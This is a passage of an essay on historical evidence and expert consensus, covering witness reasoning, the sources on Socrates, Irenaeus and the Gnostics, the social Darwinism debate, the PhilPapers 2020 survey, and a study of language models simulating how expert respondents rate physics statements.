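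Suppose a hostile witness would concede the same point 20 per cent of the time if it were true, but only 2 per cent of the time if it were false. The concession is unlikely either way, but it is ten times more likely if the point is true. It would raise the odds in the copying example from 3:1 to 30:1, which makes it stronger evidence than the testimony of all five partisans. Hostile witnesses are also less likely to have coordinated their accounts with the other side. It is therefore worth searching enemies' accounts for concessions, even when enemies wrote nearly everything that survives, as was long the case with the Gnostics of early Christianity.

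The same calculation applies when a source doesn't mention the point. With these numbers, the enemy's silence would cut the odds by less than a fifth, because enemies seldom concede anything, while a partisan's silence would halve them. The calculation also explains the warning about Charles IX: if a king would boast of a massacre whether or not he had ordered it, his confession doesn't change the odds.

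Agreement between witnesses is much stronger evidence when they agree on something detailed. In Tucker's example, someone who cannot remember a restaurant's seven-digit phone number blurts out a guess, which is worthless on its own. But if a second person who has also forgotten the number, and has not heard the first guess, blurts out the same seven digits, the chance of a coincidence is about one in ten million. The matching guesses are then good evidence, unless both people were remembering a different number, such as their hotel's. Agreement on a yes-or-no question is much weaker evidence, because seven people guessing at random would all answer yes about once in 128 tries.

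When an account comes from a single witness, detail makes it less likely to be true, because an elaborate story is less probable to begin with than a simple one. Tucker's example is "Curveball", the Iraqi defector who gave German intelligence a vivid account of mobile weapons factories. The German and American services believed him partly because his account was so elaborate, although no independent witness supported it.

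Tucker (2025), in *Historiographic Reasoning*, divides the inference into three stages. The historian first asks whether the accounts agree too closely to have separate origins, then how information travelled from the common origin to each account, and finally what that origin was. The order matters because a common origin may turn out to be a conspiracy or an earlier book. Canals Riera (2026) ranks the work among the most rigorous attempts to formalise historical reasoning.

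As the Notre Dame reviewer observes, historians do not do these calculations. Nobody could measure how likely a medieval monk was to repeat a false rumour. Tucker replies that rough magnitudes are often enough, since the gap in probability between coincidence and a common source can be enormous. That seems right for a phone number or shared copying errors. For a vague claim that several partisans repeat, the result depends heavily on the numbers the historian chooses, and the formula is mainly useful for showing which of those numbers matter.

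### When historians agree

Readers who cannot check the sources themselves often rely on agreement among historians. In *Consensus and Historiographic Knowledge*, the first chapter of his 2004 book, Tucker argues that such agreement indicates knowledge if the group is uncoerced, heterogeneous and sufficiently large. Each condition rules out another explanation for the agreement. Historians under a dictatorship may agree out of fear, those who share a nation or a creed may agree because they share its prejudices, and three or four may agree by chance. When all three conditions are met, shared knowledge is the best remaining explanation.

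The philosopher W. H. Walsh once wrote that every first-class historian in Britain held liberal views. If so, their agreement on a topic such as the Industrial Revolution would have been weak evidence. Tucker replies that E. P. Thompson, Eric Hobsbawm and Christopher Hill, all Marxists, were counterexamples at the time. In Tucker's view, Marxist and liberal historians can agree on what happened and disagree about how to interpret it.

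Many philosophers distrust consensus altogether, and *When is Consensus Knowledge Based?* cites three of them. John Stuart Mill thought people need dissent to correct their errors and to justify their true opinions, Paul Feyerabend thought science advances through a constant supply of rival theories, and Nicholas Rescher refused to link agreement with truth. Their arguments are good reasons to tolerate dissenters, but they do not show that agreement under Tucker's conditions is worthless as evidence.

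A more serious difficulty is deciding which differences between historians count. Historians with different politics and religions may still rely on the same source, because they all learned the subject from one persuasive teacher or one book. The German readers who saw Kant as a follower of Berkeley did so freely and disagreed about much else, but many had taken the comparison from a single review.

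The condition can also be misused. Vridar's *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus* (2025), a blog post that draws on Tucker, complains that critics of the theory that Jesus never existed portray its supporters as uniformly hostile to Christianity, when they include Buddhists and Christians. The portrayal may be unfair. But we can learn about the first century from a mixed group's agreement only if its members have studied the evidence, so a varied group of amateurs would not meet the condition as a varied group of specialists would.

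Tucker limits the test to what he calls scientific historiography and excludes interpretation, by which he mostly means judgments of value and importance. Two historians can agree on the causes and effects of the New Deal, while one sees a more civilised America and the other a decline in self-reliance. The Notre Dame reviewer finds such a sharp division implausible. Disputes about past thinkers support the reviewer's view, because specialists have not agreed on what Kant meant by "appearance", even though that is not a question of value.

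Kant's case better fits what Tucker calls an underdetermined historical question, one where the evidence rules out many answers but leaves several possible. Tucker's example is whether the Czechoslovak foreign minister Jan Masaryk killed himself in 1948 or was murdered. More evidence could settle that question, but it is less obvious what new document could settle the one about Kant.

### Four witnesses to Socrates

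An Athenian jury condemned Socrates to death in 399 BC. He wrote nothing, so most of what we can say about his philosophy goes back to four authors.

Of the main sources on Socrates, only Aristophanes wrote about him during his lifetime. His comedy *Clouds*, staged in 423 BC, shows Socrates hanging in a basket to study the sun and running a school where students learn to win with the weaker argument. Aristophanes and his audience could observe Socrates themselves, but Aristophanes was writing to amuse them and seems to have given Socrates the habits of intellectuals in general. The surviving text is a later, partial revision.

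Xenophon and Plato knew Socrates when they were young and he was old, and both wrote to defend him. Xenophon, a soldier, was in Asia at the time of the trial and names a friend, Hermogenes, as his informant. He also claims to have attended a dinner with Socrates that took place when Xenophon was a child. Plato puts himself at the trial but says he was absent, apparently through illness, from the deathbed conversation he narrates. Aristotle was born fifteen years after Socrates died and spent about twenty years in Plato's school.

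The four sources on Socrates are not independent. Xenophon opens his account of the trial by mentioning that others had already written about it, so he may agree with Plato partly because he had read him. Both report that a friend of Socrates consulted the oracle at Delphi, but Plato has the oracle reply that nobody was wiser than Socrates, while Xenophon has it reply that nobody was freer, more just or more self-controlled. A historian cannot tell from this whether two people remembered the same speech or one of them embellished the other's account.

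Biased accounts are more reliable when they describe public events. In 406 BC the Athenian assembly wanted to try a group of generals together, which was illegal, and Socrates, who was serving on the presiding committee, opposed it. Plato and Xenophon both tell the story, though they differ over details such as whether Socrates was chairman that day. Thousands of Athenians could have seen what happened, so inventing the story would have been risky.

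Xenophon also admits that Critias, who led a murderous oligarchy, and Alcibiades, who defected to Sparta, had kept company with Socrates. Because this hurts his defense of Socrates, and he spends pages explaining it away, historians can accept it with some confidence, although he may have admitted it only because everyone already knew.

The independence of sources is hard to establish, even on a trivial point. Aristophanes, who mocked Socrates, and Plato and Xenophon, who admired him, all have him go barefoot. But Plato's testimony adds less to that of Aristophanes than it first seems to, because the character in Plato's *Symposium* who describes Socrates walking barefoot on ice also quotes a line from *Clouds*, and the next line of the play mentions his bare feet. Socrates probably did go barefoot, since many readers would have known whether he did.

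The evidence for Socrates' doctrines is much thinner. In *Clouds* he studies nature, but in Plato's version of the defence speech he denies any knowledge of such things, and Xenophon denies that he discussed them. In Plato's *Phaedo*, however, Socrates recalls a youthful passion for natural science. This looks like an admission against interest, since the subject had damaged his reputation. It may instead be a boast like Charles IX's, or rather a literary device, because the story leads up to Plato's own theory that things like justice and beauty in our world are imperfect copies of perfect, unchanging Forms.

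In several dialogues Plato has Socrates defend the theory of Forms. Xenophon never does, but he had little taste for metaphysics, so his silence proves little. Aristotle provides better evidence. He says that Socrates searched for general definitions but, unlike Plato's followers, did not treat the things he defined as existing separately. Some scholars think Aristotle took everything he knew about Socrates from Plato's writings. But if he had relied on the *Phaedo* alone, he would have concluded the opposite. This suggests that he either heard a different account in Plato's school or drew an inference from the dialogues that don't mention Forms.

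In 1818, Friedrich Schleiermacher, a German theologian and translator of Plato, proposed a way of combining the witnesses' accounts. He asked what Socrates must have been like to give Plato reason to portray him as he did, without contradicting Xenophon's report of his character. Like Tucker's final stage, this is an inference about what the common origin was like. One weakness is that a gifted writer can build a detailed portrait from very little.

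Sceptics think the historical Socrates cannot be recovered. Olof Gigon argued in 1947 that the surviving portraits are literature, and more recently Louis-André Dorion argued that scholars should compare the portraits and stop looking for the man behind them. Their best evidence is that conversations with Socrates were a recognised literary genre, which Aristotle grouped with dramatic sketches in his *Poetics*. Langlois and Seignobos held the same view of legends. They wrote that removing the miracles from a legend and keeping the rest as history is like throwing out Puss in Boots and keeping the Marquis of Carabas as a historical figure.

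The sceptics have a strong case about the details of Socrates' philosophy but a weak one about his life. The evidence for the trial, the charges, the committee and the company he kept consists of public facts or admissions that hurt the writer's own case. He probably questioned people about ethics and asked for definitions. A careful summary would attribute almost any more specific view to Plato's Socrates or Xenophon's.

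### What witnesses cannot settle

Langlois and Seignobos held that a single document cannot establish that an event took place, because the author may have lied or made a mistake. One document is enough, however, to show that somebody had a certain thought, because somebody must have had it to write it down. Historians of doctrines therefore have to understand a document but don't need other witnesses to corroborate it. Langlois and Seignobos told historians to determine the meaning of a debatable text before drawing any facts from it.

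They spent far more effort on testing testimony than on that earlier step, which was reasonable for their purposes. But testing testimony doesn't address the main problem in interpreting Kant. He certainly wrote the *Critique*, and there is no hostile witness's account to test, but two-world and one-world readers still disagree about which of his sentences to read as loosely worded.

Multiplying odds also requires a claim that makes each report more or less likely. "Socrates said that he lacked wisdom" is such a claim, and Plato and Aristotle both support something close to it. What he meant by it is disputed. In the *Republic*, an opponent dismisses his professions of ignorance as a pose. In Plato's version of Socrates' defence speech, Socrates also claims to know that doing wrong is bad. The American scholar Gregory Vlastos concluded that Socrates used "know" in two senses, denying that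 he had certainty while claiming the kind of knowledge that survives cross-examination. Another reader might take the denial at face value and treat the claim to moral knowledge as a slip. A newly discovered witness who reported the same words would make it more certain that Socrates spoke them, but would not help historians choose among these readings.

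## Cases in which a dominant account was overturned

New sources on Socrates are unlikely to turn up, but new sources on the Gnostics did in 1945, when farmers near Nag Hammadi, in Upper Egypt, dug up thirteen old books containing about fifty works in Coptic, the language of Egypt's Christians. "Gnostics" is a loose name for religious groups, many of them Christian, that flourished in the second and third centuries. They are best known for teaching that a lesser power made this world and that people escape it through knowledge (*gnosis* in Greek) of a higher God.

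### The Gnostics and their opponents

Before the modern finds of Gnostic texts, historians knew the Gnostics mainly from their opponents' writings. The most important opponent was Irenaeus, who became bishop of Lyon in about 177 and soon afterwards wrote a long work called *Against Heresies*. In Book I, Chapter 29, he wrote that the Gnostics had sprung up "like mushrooms growing out of the ground". He connected them with the followers of Simon, a magician whom the apostle Peter rebukes in the Bible. In his account, true Christianity came first and the Gnostics corrupted it.

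This account lasted partly because it was so early. *Against all heresies*, a book chapter on Gnosticism before modern scholarship, observes that the Gnostics first appear in history in Irenaeus's work, and that both Catholics and Orthodox honour him as a saint. Later opponents of heresy, such as Epiphanius and Theodoret, copied from him, so their agreement with him was often not independent. Scribes also kept copying Irenaeus's book, while few copied the Gnostics' own writings.

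Modern scholars dropped most of the abuse but still depended on the same reports. In the early 1930s the Berlin church historian Hans Lietzmann described Gnosticism as a pagan movement that joined forces with Christianity in the second century. The Nag Hammadi texts have changed this picture completely, according to the preface to Thomassen's *The Coherence of “Gnosticism”* (2021), which recounts Lietzmann's view.

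The best check on Irenaeus is the *Apocryphon of John*, or *Secret Book of John*, in which Christ reveals the origin of the world to the apostle John. Three copies turned up at Nag Hammadi. A fourth had been in Berlin since 1896, and in 1907 the scholar Carl Schmidt pointed out that it contained the myth Irenaeus had summarised. A burst water pipe at the printer's and two world wars delayed publication of the Berlin copy until 1955.

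Irenaeus got the first part of the myth largely right. In both accounts, a female power, Barbelo, asks an unnameable Father for Foreknowledge, Incorruption and Eternal Life. He consents, and each comes forth as a separate being. She then produces a light, which is Christ, and the Father anoints it with his goodness. Four luminaries follow, called Armogenes, Raguel, David and Eleleth in Irenaeus and Harmozel, Oroiael, Daveithe and Eleleth in the Coptic copies. A younger being, Sophia (Wisdom), then produces an ignorant ruler without the Father's approval. He makes the lower world and announces that he is a jealous God and that there is no other. The two accounts share so many odd names and incidents that Irenaeus must have read this book or a closely related one.

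The *Apocryphon* helps correct the English version of Irenaeus. His nineteenth-century translators wrote that "a mighty power" carried the ruler away from his mother. The Latin can also mean that the ruler carried off a great power from her, which is what he does in the *Apocryphon*. He later breathes the stolen power into Adam, and this is how human beings come to have something divine in them.

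Irenaeus is more misleading about how the myth begins and ends. He says these people suppose that a nameless father exists "somewhere or other". The *Apocryphon* spends pages explaining why even "perfect" and "divine" fall short of that Father, and a reader of Plato would have recognised this as serious theology. Irenaeus then stops just after the ruler's boast, so his readers never learn what the myth was for. The *Apocryphon* goes on to retell Genesis as far as the Flood, correcting Moses along the way, and answers John's questions about which souls will reach salvation. Irenaeus also omits its rather funny comment on the boast, that the ruler would have no one to be jealous of if there were no other god.

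Irenaeus may not be to blame for every difference between his account and the *Apocryphon*. He says that Sophia went wrong because she had no partner, whereas in the *Apocryphon* she has one and acts without his consent. But the four Coptic copies differ from one another, and two are much longer than the others. Scribes made them at least a century and a half after Irenaeus wrote, from translations of a lost Greek text. He may have had an earlier version that stopped where he stops. The comparison is therefore better evidence that he was accurate than that he was dishonest, because the differences could have several causes but only a shared source explains the agreements.

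Irenaeus's accusations about conduct are harder to check. Elsewhere in *Against Heresies* he charges some groups with seducing women, but the Nag Hammadi texts tend to recommend self-denial, which is some evidence against the charge. Still, seducers would not necessarily have written down what they did, and if monks owned the collection, as many scholars think, they had a reason to prefer ascetic books.

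Revisions of a dominant account can also go too far. *Irenaeus and the Gnostics*, an online essay from Early Christian Texts, argues that Irenaeus attacked a straw man and that all the groups who relied on *gnosis* shared his belief in the unity and goodness of the God of Genesis. This is hard to reconcile with the *Apocryphon*, whose ignorant ruler boasts in words that the Bible gives to God. Irenaeus had good reason to think that its author despised the maker of this world.

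### Whether there was such a thing as Gnosticism

The manuscripts also led scholars to question the category of Gnosticism. In *Rethinking "Gnosticism"* (1996), Michael Williams examined the traits that handbooks attributed to the Gnostics, such as hatred of the body and the belief that only people born with a certain nature can be saved. He found these traits fitted some texts badly and others not at all. He proposed grouping the texts by a more definite feature, such as belief in a creator who ranks below the highest God.

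Karen King's *What Is Gnosticism?* (2003) is about where the category came from. Irenaeus wanted to define true Christianity by contrast with a false version. King argued that modern scholars kept asking his questions about the error's origin and essence, even after they stopped regarding it as an error. The noun "Gnosticism" dates only from the seventeenth century, when the English philosopher Henry More used it. If King is right, new manuscripts could not correct the framing by themselves, because scholars classified them under the old category. People still call the Nag Hammadi books a Gnostic library, although they include a passage of Plato's *Republic*.

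Specialists have not settled what should replace the category. Thomassen agrees that it hides diversity and comes from ancient attacks on heresy, but he finds it unsatisfying to conclude only that the texts are diverse. He starts again from Irenaeus's report on a specific group called "the Gnostics". Litwa (2024), in *Did “The Gnostic Heresy” Influence Valentinus?*, replies that there is too little evidence that Irenaeus's phrase "the gnostic heresy" referred to a particular group that held the theology of chapter 29. Part of the argument still depends on how to read a few lines by Irenaeus, a hostile bishop, although about fifty new texts are available.

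### Hofstadter's social Darwinists

In the dispute over "social Darwinism", historians changed their minds by rereading evidence that was already in libraries and, later, by searching it electronically. The term usually refers to the belief that competition should weed out the weak in human society, as natural selection does in nature. The two standard examples are Herbert Spencer, the English philosopher who coined "survival of the fittest", and William Graham Sumner, a Yale professor who defended free markets.

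The American historian Richard Hofstadter made this the standard picture with *Social Darwinism in American Thought* (1944), in which he wrote that American society "saw its own image in the tooth-and-claw version of ...". In his account, people used Darwinism to defend ruthless business competition until the 1890s. Reformers then discredited that argument, while nationalists and racists took up a collective version, in which the struggle was between peoples. He thought this version had also largely lost its influence in America by the end of the First World War.

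Hofstadter had grown up in the Depression, and in a 1939 letter he said that he hated capitalism. Columbia Magazine's *Richard Hofstadter* quotes his later remark that he had always begun "with a concern with some present reality". When the book came out, its first readers were at war with the Nazis, and sociologists who followed Talcott Parsons were trying to separate their subject from biology. Both groups had a use for a term that covered greed, racism and bad science together. By 1984 the Democratic Party was using the term in its platform, offering Americans a choice "between social decency and social Darwinism".

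Readers also simplified the book. Leonard (2009) argues in *Origins of the myth of social Darwinism* that there are in effect two Hofstadters in it. One attacks the defenders of free markets as social Darwinists. The other records that some of the progressive reformers who opposed them used biology to support eugenics (the control of human breeding), racism and empire, which he calls "Darwinian collectivism". All nineteen reviews that Leonard found noted the first argument, but several missed or blurred the second. Later scholars hardly ever used the term "Darwinian collectivism".

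This mattered because the neglected argument dealt with reformers' support for eugenics. Royal Meeker, later the US commissioner of labor under Woodrow Wilson, preferred a minimum wage to wage subsidies because it would put "unfit" workers out of a job. The state could then support them and stop them from having children. A reader who has learned that social Darwinists opposed reform would not expect reformers to make this argument.

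### Counting the term

The historian Robert Bannister made the main challenge in a 1979 book, whose argument he summarises in the 1988 preface to *Social Darwinism*. A social Darwinist, he writes, was "something nobody wanted to be". He argues that defenders of free markets seldom appealed to Darwin and were often nervous about him, while their opponents appealed to him more and accused everyone else of misusing him.

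Spencer and Sumner, the two standard examples of social Darwinists, fit the label poorly. Spencer published a theory of evolution before Darwin's *Origin of Species* appeared. Leonard points out that Spencer thought people improved themselves by effort and passed the improvements on to their children, whereas Darwin's theory relies on the selection of chance variations. Sumner mentioned Darwin only a few times in his main treatise. Both men opposed imperialism. One of Hofstadter's first reviewers noticed part of the problem and called the book's subject "perhaps seven-tenths Herbert Spencerism".

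The economist Geoffrey Hodgson then searched for the term "social Darwinism" itself in JSTOR, a digital archive of scholarly journals that was at the time almost entirely in English. *Social Darwinism in Anglophone Academic Journals* (Hodgson, 2004) reports that, of more than 42,000 articles and reviews published up to the outbreak of war in 1914, only nine contained the term, while 2,786 mentioned Spencer. Only one author used the term for his own view, and he meant a kind of eugenics. The sociologist Lester Ward, who had agreed to comment on that author's paper at a conference, had expected it to be about race struggle.

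Leonard found 49 uses of the term among about 216,000 items from 1916 to 1943, and 4,258 among nearly 2.5 million from 1944 to 2007. Part of that increase reflects the larger number of items, but the rate also rose more than sevenfold, from about 2 to about 17 per 10,000 items. A third of the later uses appear alongside a mention of Spencer or Sumner.

Hodgson (2024) repeated the search in *Social Darwinism Revisited*, after the archive had grown and contained much more in other languages. He found 126 items that used the term up to 1939, most of them not in English. The term was still rare, and critics were still almost the only people who used it. In 2004 he had found nobody who called Sumner a social Darwinist before Hofstadter did, but he now found that the sociologist Bernhard Stern had done so in 1933.

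### In defence of Hofstadter

The counts show that Hofstadter applied a label his subjects had not used, but he may still have been right about their ideas. Historians find the word "Renaissance" useful even though nobody in fifteenth-century Florence spoke of living in one. Hodgson accepts that a wrong label does not mean there was nothing to label. His count is strong evidence that no school of thinkers called themselves social Darwinists, but much weaker evidence about how people argued.

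People did sometimes argue roughly as Hofstadter described. Around 1880 Sumner declared that "the law of the survival of the fittest was not made by man" and that by interfering with it people could only produce "the survival of the unfittest". Bannister replies that Sumner knew little or nothing about Darwinism at the time and gave up the phrase after critics attacked him for it. This is a good answer to the claim that Sumner got his economics from Darwin, but a weaker one to the claim that he used evolutionary language to make competition sound like a law of nature.

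In 1988 Bannister described Darwinian language as a minor part of social thought. Searchable archives later turned up thousands of social uses of phrases such as "struggle for existence" between 1870 and 1900, and Bannister (2006), in an essay also called *Social Darwinism*, withdrew the claim that they were rare. He kept his main conclusion because most of the examples were decorative. Writers applied "survival of the fittest" to opera sets, Spanish headdresses and yoga, and advertisers soon used it to sell whiskey. But the advertisers' use of the phrase to praise the winning product may show that the idea had become common sense, which is close to what Hofstadter believed.

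After reading an early draft, Hofstadter replied that Bannister read sources with "a fineness of distinction" that logic might justify, but that intellectual history proceeds "by more gross distinctions than you are aware of". Businessmen who had never opened the *Origin of Species* could still have picked up a rough idea of it and used it. But this defence makes Hofstadter's claim very hard to test, since a historian can attribute a vague idea to almost anyone.

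Much of the remaining dispute is therefore about definition. A colleague told Bannister that he had defined social Darwinism "so that no one counts". Bannister complained in turn that some British scholars defined it so broadly that almost everyone counted. In 1997 Mike Hawkins treated it as a world view with five elements, and he included the American philosophers William James and John Dewey. *Social Darwinism* (O'Connell and Ruse, 2021) still traces a tradition from Darwin and Spencer into American thought. Hodgson objects that O'Connell and Ruse decided what the term meant and then found people to fit it, which is close to the error that Skinner called the mythology of doctrines.

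The revisionists have commitments too. Hodgson wants economists to use more Darwinian ideas and believes that fear of the label holds them back, though he admits that his evidence for this is anecdotal. He also stresses that Hofstadter, Stern and another writer who helped to change the term's meaning sympathised with the Soviet Union. He raises the possibility that Moscow was involved in the campaign, but says there is no clear evidence for it. Reason, a free-market magazine, welcomed Leonard's article as showing that Hofstadter's claims bore almost no resemblance to the real Spencer. These commitments don't affect the counts, which anyone can repeat, but they are a reason to be more careful with interpretations of them.

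### What famous reversals can show

In 2007 a front-page article in the New York Times said that social Darwinists like Spencer had used evolution to justify colonialism. The paper printed a correction a week later, because Spencer had opposed colonialism and had said so in print in 1851. Bannister's book had been out for 28 years when the article appeared. In November 2025 Hodgson was still arguing against the old account in the Historical Association's magazine.

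Textbooks can be just as slow. According to Bannister, they were spreading Hofstadter's version to American students by the early 1960s, even though the historian Irvin Wyllie had argued in a 1959 article that few businessmen had invoked Darwin at all. These examples show that a framing can persist after the evidence for it has fallen away, and that textbooks may adopt one after specialists have begun to challenge it. They are too few to show how long the delay usually is.

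Critics of a framing can also help keep it in use. Williams and King both put "Gnosticism" in the titles of books that question the category, and Hodgson's articles add to the number of texts in which Spencer's name appears near "social Darwinism". A count of those texts would not distinguish writers who accept the connection from those who deny it.

The two cases do not show how often dominant accounts turn out to be wrong. People discuss them because the reversals are famous, and hardly anyone publishes an article saying that the usual view of a minor philosopher has held up. To estimate the rate, a researcher could draw a random sample of claims from textbooks from, say, 1950 and ask specialists which ones they still accept. The familiar account would be a sensible starting point for a model if nine out of ten claims had survived, but a poor one if only half had.

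A reversal doesn't prove that the newer account is right, either. Irenaeus turned out to be a better witness to the myth than some of his modern critics allow, and both Hodgson and Bannister had to correct themselves when they could search more text. A model that always preferred the revisionist would tell students that nobody defended competition in evolutionary language, which is false. A fair short answer about Spencer might run:

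Spencer coined "survival of the fittest" and thought competition improved people. He never called himself a social Darwinist, and his theory of evolution differed from Darwin's. The label became common after Richard Hofstadter's 1944 book, and historians still disagree about whether it fits.

Anyone who uses such a case to test a model has to decide beforehand which parts of an answer like this are settled. The first two sentences are settled, but a grader who marked a model down for calling Spencer a social Darwinist would be taking a side in the dispute over the third.

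## Surveys of how specialists divide

A grader who wants to know whether specialists have settled a question usually has to rely on a review article or one scholar's impression of the field. Surveys have also counted opinions on a few disputes about past philosophers. In autumn 2020, the PhilPapers Survey went out to 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it. Six of its 100 multiple-choice questions were about the history of philosophy, and three of those asked what view a dead philosopher held.

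One of the three questions was about David Hume, who argued that no reasoning can justify our belief that the future will resemble the past, but that human nature makes us believe it anyway. Readers who call him a sceptic stress the first claim, while those who call him a naturalist stress his attempt to explain belief as a part of nature. The question about Plato was whether he thought people could know anything besides the Forms. He seems to deny this in the *Republic*, but in the *Meno* he speaks of a man who knows the road to a town. The question about Kant was whether he held a one-world or a two-world view. Respondents also said whether they preferred rational reconstruction or contextual history as a method. The answers and headcounts in this table come from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*.

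| Question | Leading answer | Second answer | Other | Answered | Skipped or unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hume | Naturalist, 54.9% | Sceptic, 36.5% | 15.8% | 872 | 263 |
| Kant | One world, 45.4% | Two worlds, 34.9% | 20.1% | 722 | 415 |
| Plato | Knowledge only of Forms, 52.8% | Knowledge also of concrete things, 28.2% | 19.2% | 634 | 491 |
| Method | Rational reconstruction, 60.8% | Contextual, 44.4% | 12.0% | 936 | 219 |

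The percentages cover respondents who accepted or leaned towards an answer, and exclude those who skipped the question or did not know the issue well enough. Some rows add up to more than 100 because respondents could endorse both answers. On method, 42.9 per cent chose only rational reconstruction and 26.8 per cent chose only contextual history, so roughly 18 per cent chose both, the position Rorty favoured. About 8 per cent called Hume both a sceptic and a naturalist, which suggests that the dispute is partly about emphasis. Hardly anyone gave both answers about Kant.

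The "other" category combines several attitudes that a fair summary would keep separate. *PhilPapers Survey 2020* lists "too unclear to answer", "There is no fact of the matter" and "Agnostic/undecided" among the possible responses. A scholar who thinks "one world or two" is a bad question is therefore counted under "other" along with one who cannot decide.

No more than 55 per cent of respondents accepted any one reading of Hume, Kant or Plato, and neither reading of Kant had a majority. A model that tells a student without qualification that Kant believed in two worlds states as fact a view that about a third of these respondents accept. The result was clearer when respondents were asked whether they preferred the early or the late Wittgenstein (57.5 per cent chose the late and 24.6 per cent the early), but their preferences don't show how they interpret either one.

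### Who answered

The headline figures are less reliable than they look. The historical questions were among 60 that each went to a random sixth of the respondents, or about 300 people. Typically, about 800 more people saw each question because they had volunteered to answer more than the required 50. These volunteers were more likely to be men and to work in the analytic tradition, which dominates English-speaking philosophy departments. Among all respondents, specialists in metaphysics, epistemology and related fields were over-represented by about half, and historians of philosophy were under-represented by about a quarter.

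Correcting for these biases greatly changes the result on the question about method. Among everyone who saw the question, including those who skipped it, rational reconstruction led by 49.3 per cent to 36.0. Among those who had to answer it, the lead was 49.8 to 45.5, and weighting for gender and specialization narrowed it to 50.1 to 47.8. Most of the apparent preference for rational reconstruction therefore came from who had volunteered.

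On Kant, the correction has the opposite effect. The one-world reading led by 28.8 per cent to 22.1 among everyone who saw the question, and by 36.7 to 23.2 after the correction, so its lead doubled. The corrected figures are rough too, because a sample of 300 has a margin of error of five or six points. Weighting also cannot correct for every kind of self-selection. For example, Kant scholars who dislike multiple-choice questions about Kant may have ignored the invitation.

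Many people who study past thinkers never received the survey. It went to philosophy departments, which left out Skinner's fellow historians in departments of history and politics. Outside six English-speaking countries, it included only philosophers who had published in English. Of the 1,785 who completed it, 1,430 described themselves as analytic and 113 as continental, the label for a tradition that draws mainly on German and French thinkers such as Hegel and Derrida. Of the respondents, 1,004 worked in the United States, 56 in Germany and 10 in France. It would be risky to treat the result as the state of opinion on a German author whom Germans have argued about for more than two centuries.

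### Choosing a reference distribution

A reference distribution is a measured spread of expert opinion against which someone can compare a model's answers. Whoever makes the comparison must first decide whose opinion counts, and that choice can reverse the result. The survey's most dramatic example is the existence of God. Leaving "other" answers aside, 78 per cent of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 17 per cent of everyone else. A model whose answers matched those of philosophers in general would therefore badly misrepresent the specialists.

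The difference was smaller for historical method. Among specialists in the history of Western philosophy, 57.9 per cent favoured rational reconstruction, alone or together with contextual history, compared with 74.1 per cent of other philosophers.

The survey lists no statistically significant differences between specialists and others on how to read Hume, Kant or Plato. This is only weak evidence that the two groups agree. If 100 of the roughly 580 people who chose a side on Kant were specialists, a ten-point gap between them and the rest would fall just short of significance. The survey's categories are also too broad to identify experts on a particular philosopher, because a specialist in "17th/18th Century Philosophy" may have spent a career on Locke. Although 188 respondents said they regarded their work as Kantian, a follower of Kant is not necessarily an expert on what he meant.

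The choice of group matters even if both gave the same percentages, because they would have reached their answers in different ways. A metaphysician who last read the *Critique* as an undergraduate may be repeating a textbook. If a model's answers matched those of philosophers in general, the reason might be only that both had learned from the same secondary sources. Agreement with people who have worked through the disputed passages would be more informative.

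Surveys of specialists can also be biased by who chooses to specialize. Belief in God probably leads some people to study the philosophy of religion, which would help to explain the 78 per cent. Kant specialists may similarly favour the one-world reading, which appeals partly because it seems to make transcendental idealism defensible. A philosopher who thinks the doctrine is a blunder has less reason to spend twenty years on it. This is a smaller worry for questions about what a thinker meant than for questions about what is true, because people often study authors they disagree with. For a disputed reading, the best available choice is therefore to rely on specialists in that thinker and report the figures for philosophers in general beside theirs. The 2020 survey supplies only the general figures.

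### What a percentage leaves out

Respondents chose from answers supplied by the survey's editors, though they could also combine these or add their own. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers, the two philosophers who ran the survey, concede that not everybody noticed they could do this, and accept the common complaint that the supplied answers were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive. They also accept that the questions leaned heavily towards certain traditions, and say that they had trouble finding questions from other traditions that enough respondents would know.

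The Hume question shows how a fixed pair of options can hide a position. Millican (2024), a Hume scholar at Oxford, traces the habit of debating Hume in terms of "scepticism" and "naturalism" to Norman Kemp Smith's influence. Millican disputes the view that Hume's naturalism gives a general answer to his scepticism. He draws distinctions within each term and argues that Hume responded to his main philosophical challenges in importantly different ways. Someone who agrees with Millican could tick "sceptic", "naturalist", both or "other", but none of these answers would convey their view. A model that reproduced the survey's percentages exactly would also reproduce Kemp Smith's framing.

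*Where the Light Is Better*, an essay in The Point by a critic with misgivings about the survey, notes that the survey's existence and form reveal something about philosophy in the early twenty-first century. Whether or not the survey is a good guide to Kant, a future historian could use it as a primary source for which questions philosophers in 2020 thought worth asking about him.

The historical questions were also new in 2020, so there is no trend to report. On the 30 questions that the survey repeated from 2009, most views shifted by less than two points among people who answered both times. This suggests that a six-year-old figure still has some use. But new generations replace old ones, so anyone who uses the Kant figures should give their date.

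Even an ideal survey would measure opinion rather than evidence. The 45.4 per cent figure does not mean the one-world reading has a 45.4 per cent chance of being right, and the organisers did not claim that a philosophical view is truer because more philosophers hold it. The figures can show that a dispute exists and roughly how large each side is, but a reader deciding which side to join has to look at the passages and the arguments.

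### Language models as survey respondents

If a model could reproduce how experts divide, researchers might use it to fill the gaps in surveys like this one. The closest test so far is Pizzochero and Dellaferrera's *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), which built on a 2024 survey in the philosophy of science by Henne and colleagues. In that survey, 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated 30 statements about physics from 0 ("completely wrong") to 100 ("exactly right"). Pizzochero and Dellaferrera had a language model impersonate each of the 535 respondents and rate the same statements.

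The prompt for each physicist gave their field, their years of experience, and whether their work was theoretical or experimental, and basic or applied. The prompt for each philosopher gave their declared position in the debate over scientific realism, roughly the view that successful science describes the world as it really is. The main test used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model released before the survey was published, so it could not have memorised the results.

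On average, the model's mean rating of a statement differed from the human mean by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. The gap was 0.3 points when physicists rated "Electrons exist" but 24.6 points when they rated a statement that general relativity is a tool for prediction and does not reveal an underlying order of nature. Although the prompts gave the model the philosophers' declared positions, including structural realism, it matched their ratings no more closely than the physicists'. Its largest gap for philosophers, 21.4 points, was on a statement of structural realism, the view that physics gets the structure of the world right but cannot reveal what the world is made of.

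Groups with similar average ratings can differ widely in how much their members disagree. If half of a group rates a statement at 10 and the other half at 90, the mean is 50, the same as in a group where everyone answers 50. The model's ratings varied less than the human ratings, whose standard deviation was larger by 14.7 points for physicists and 12.2 for philosophers. The model's ratings usually formed a bell shape, whereas the human ratings were either spread evenly across the scale or concentrated at one end.

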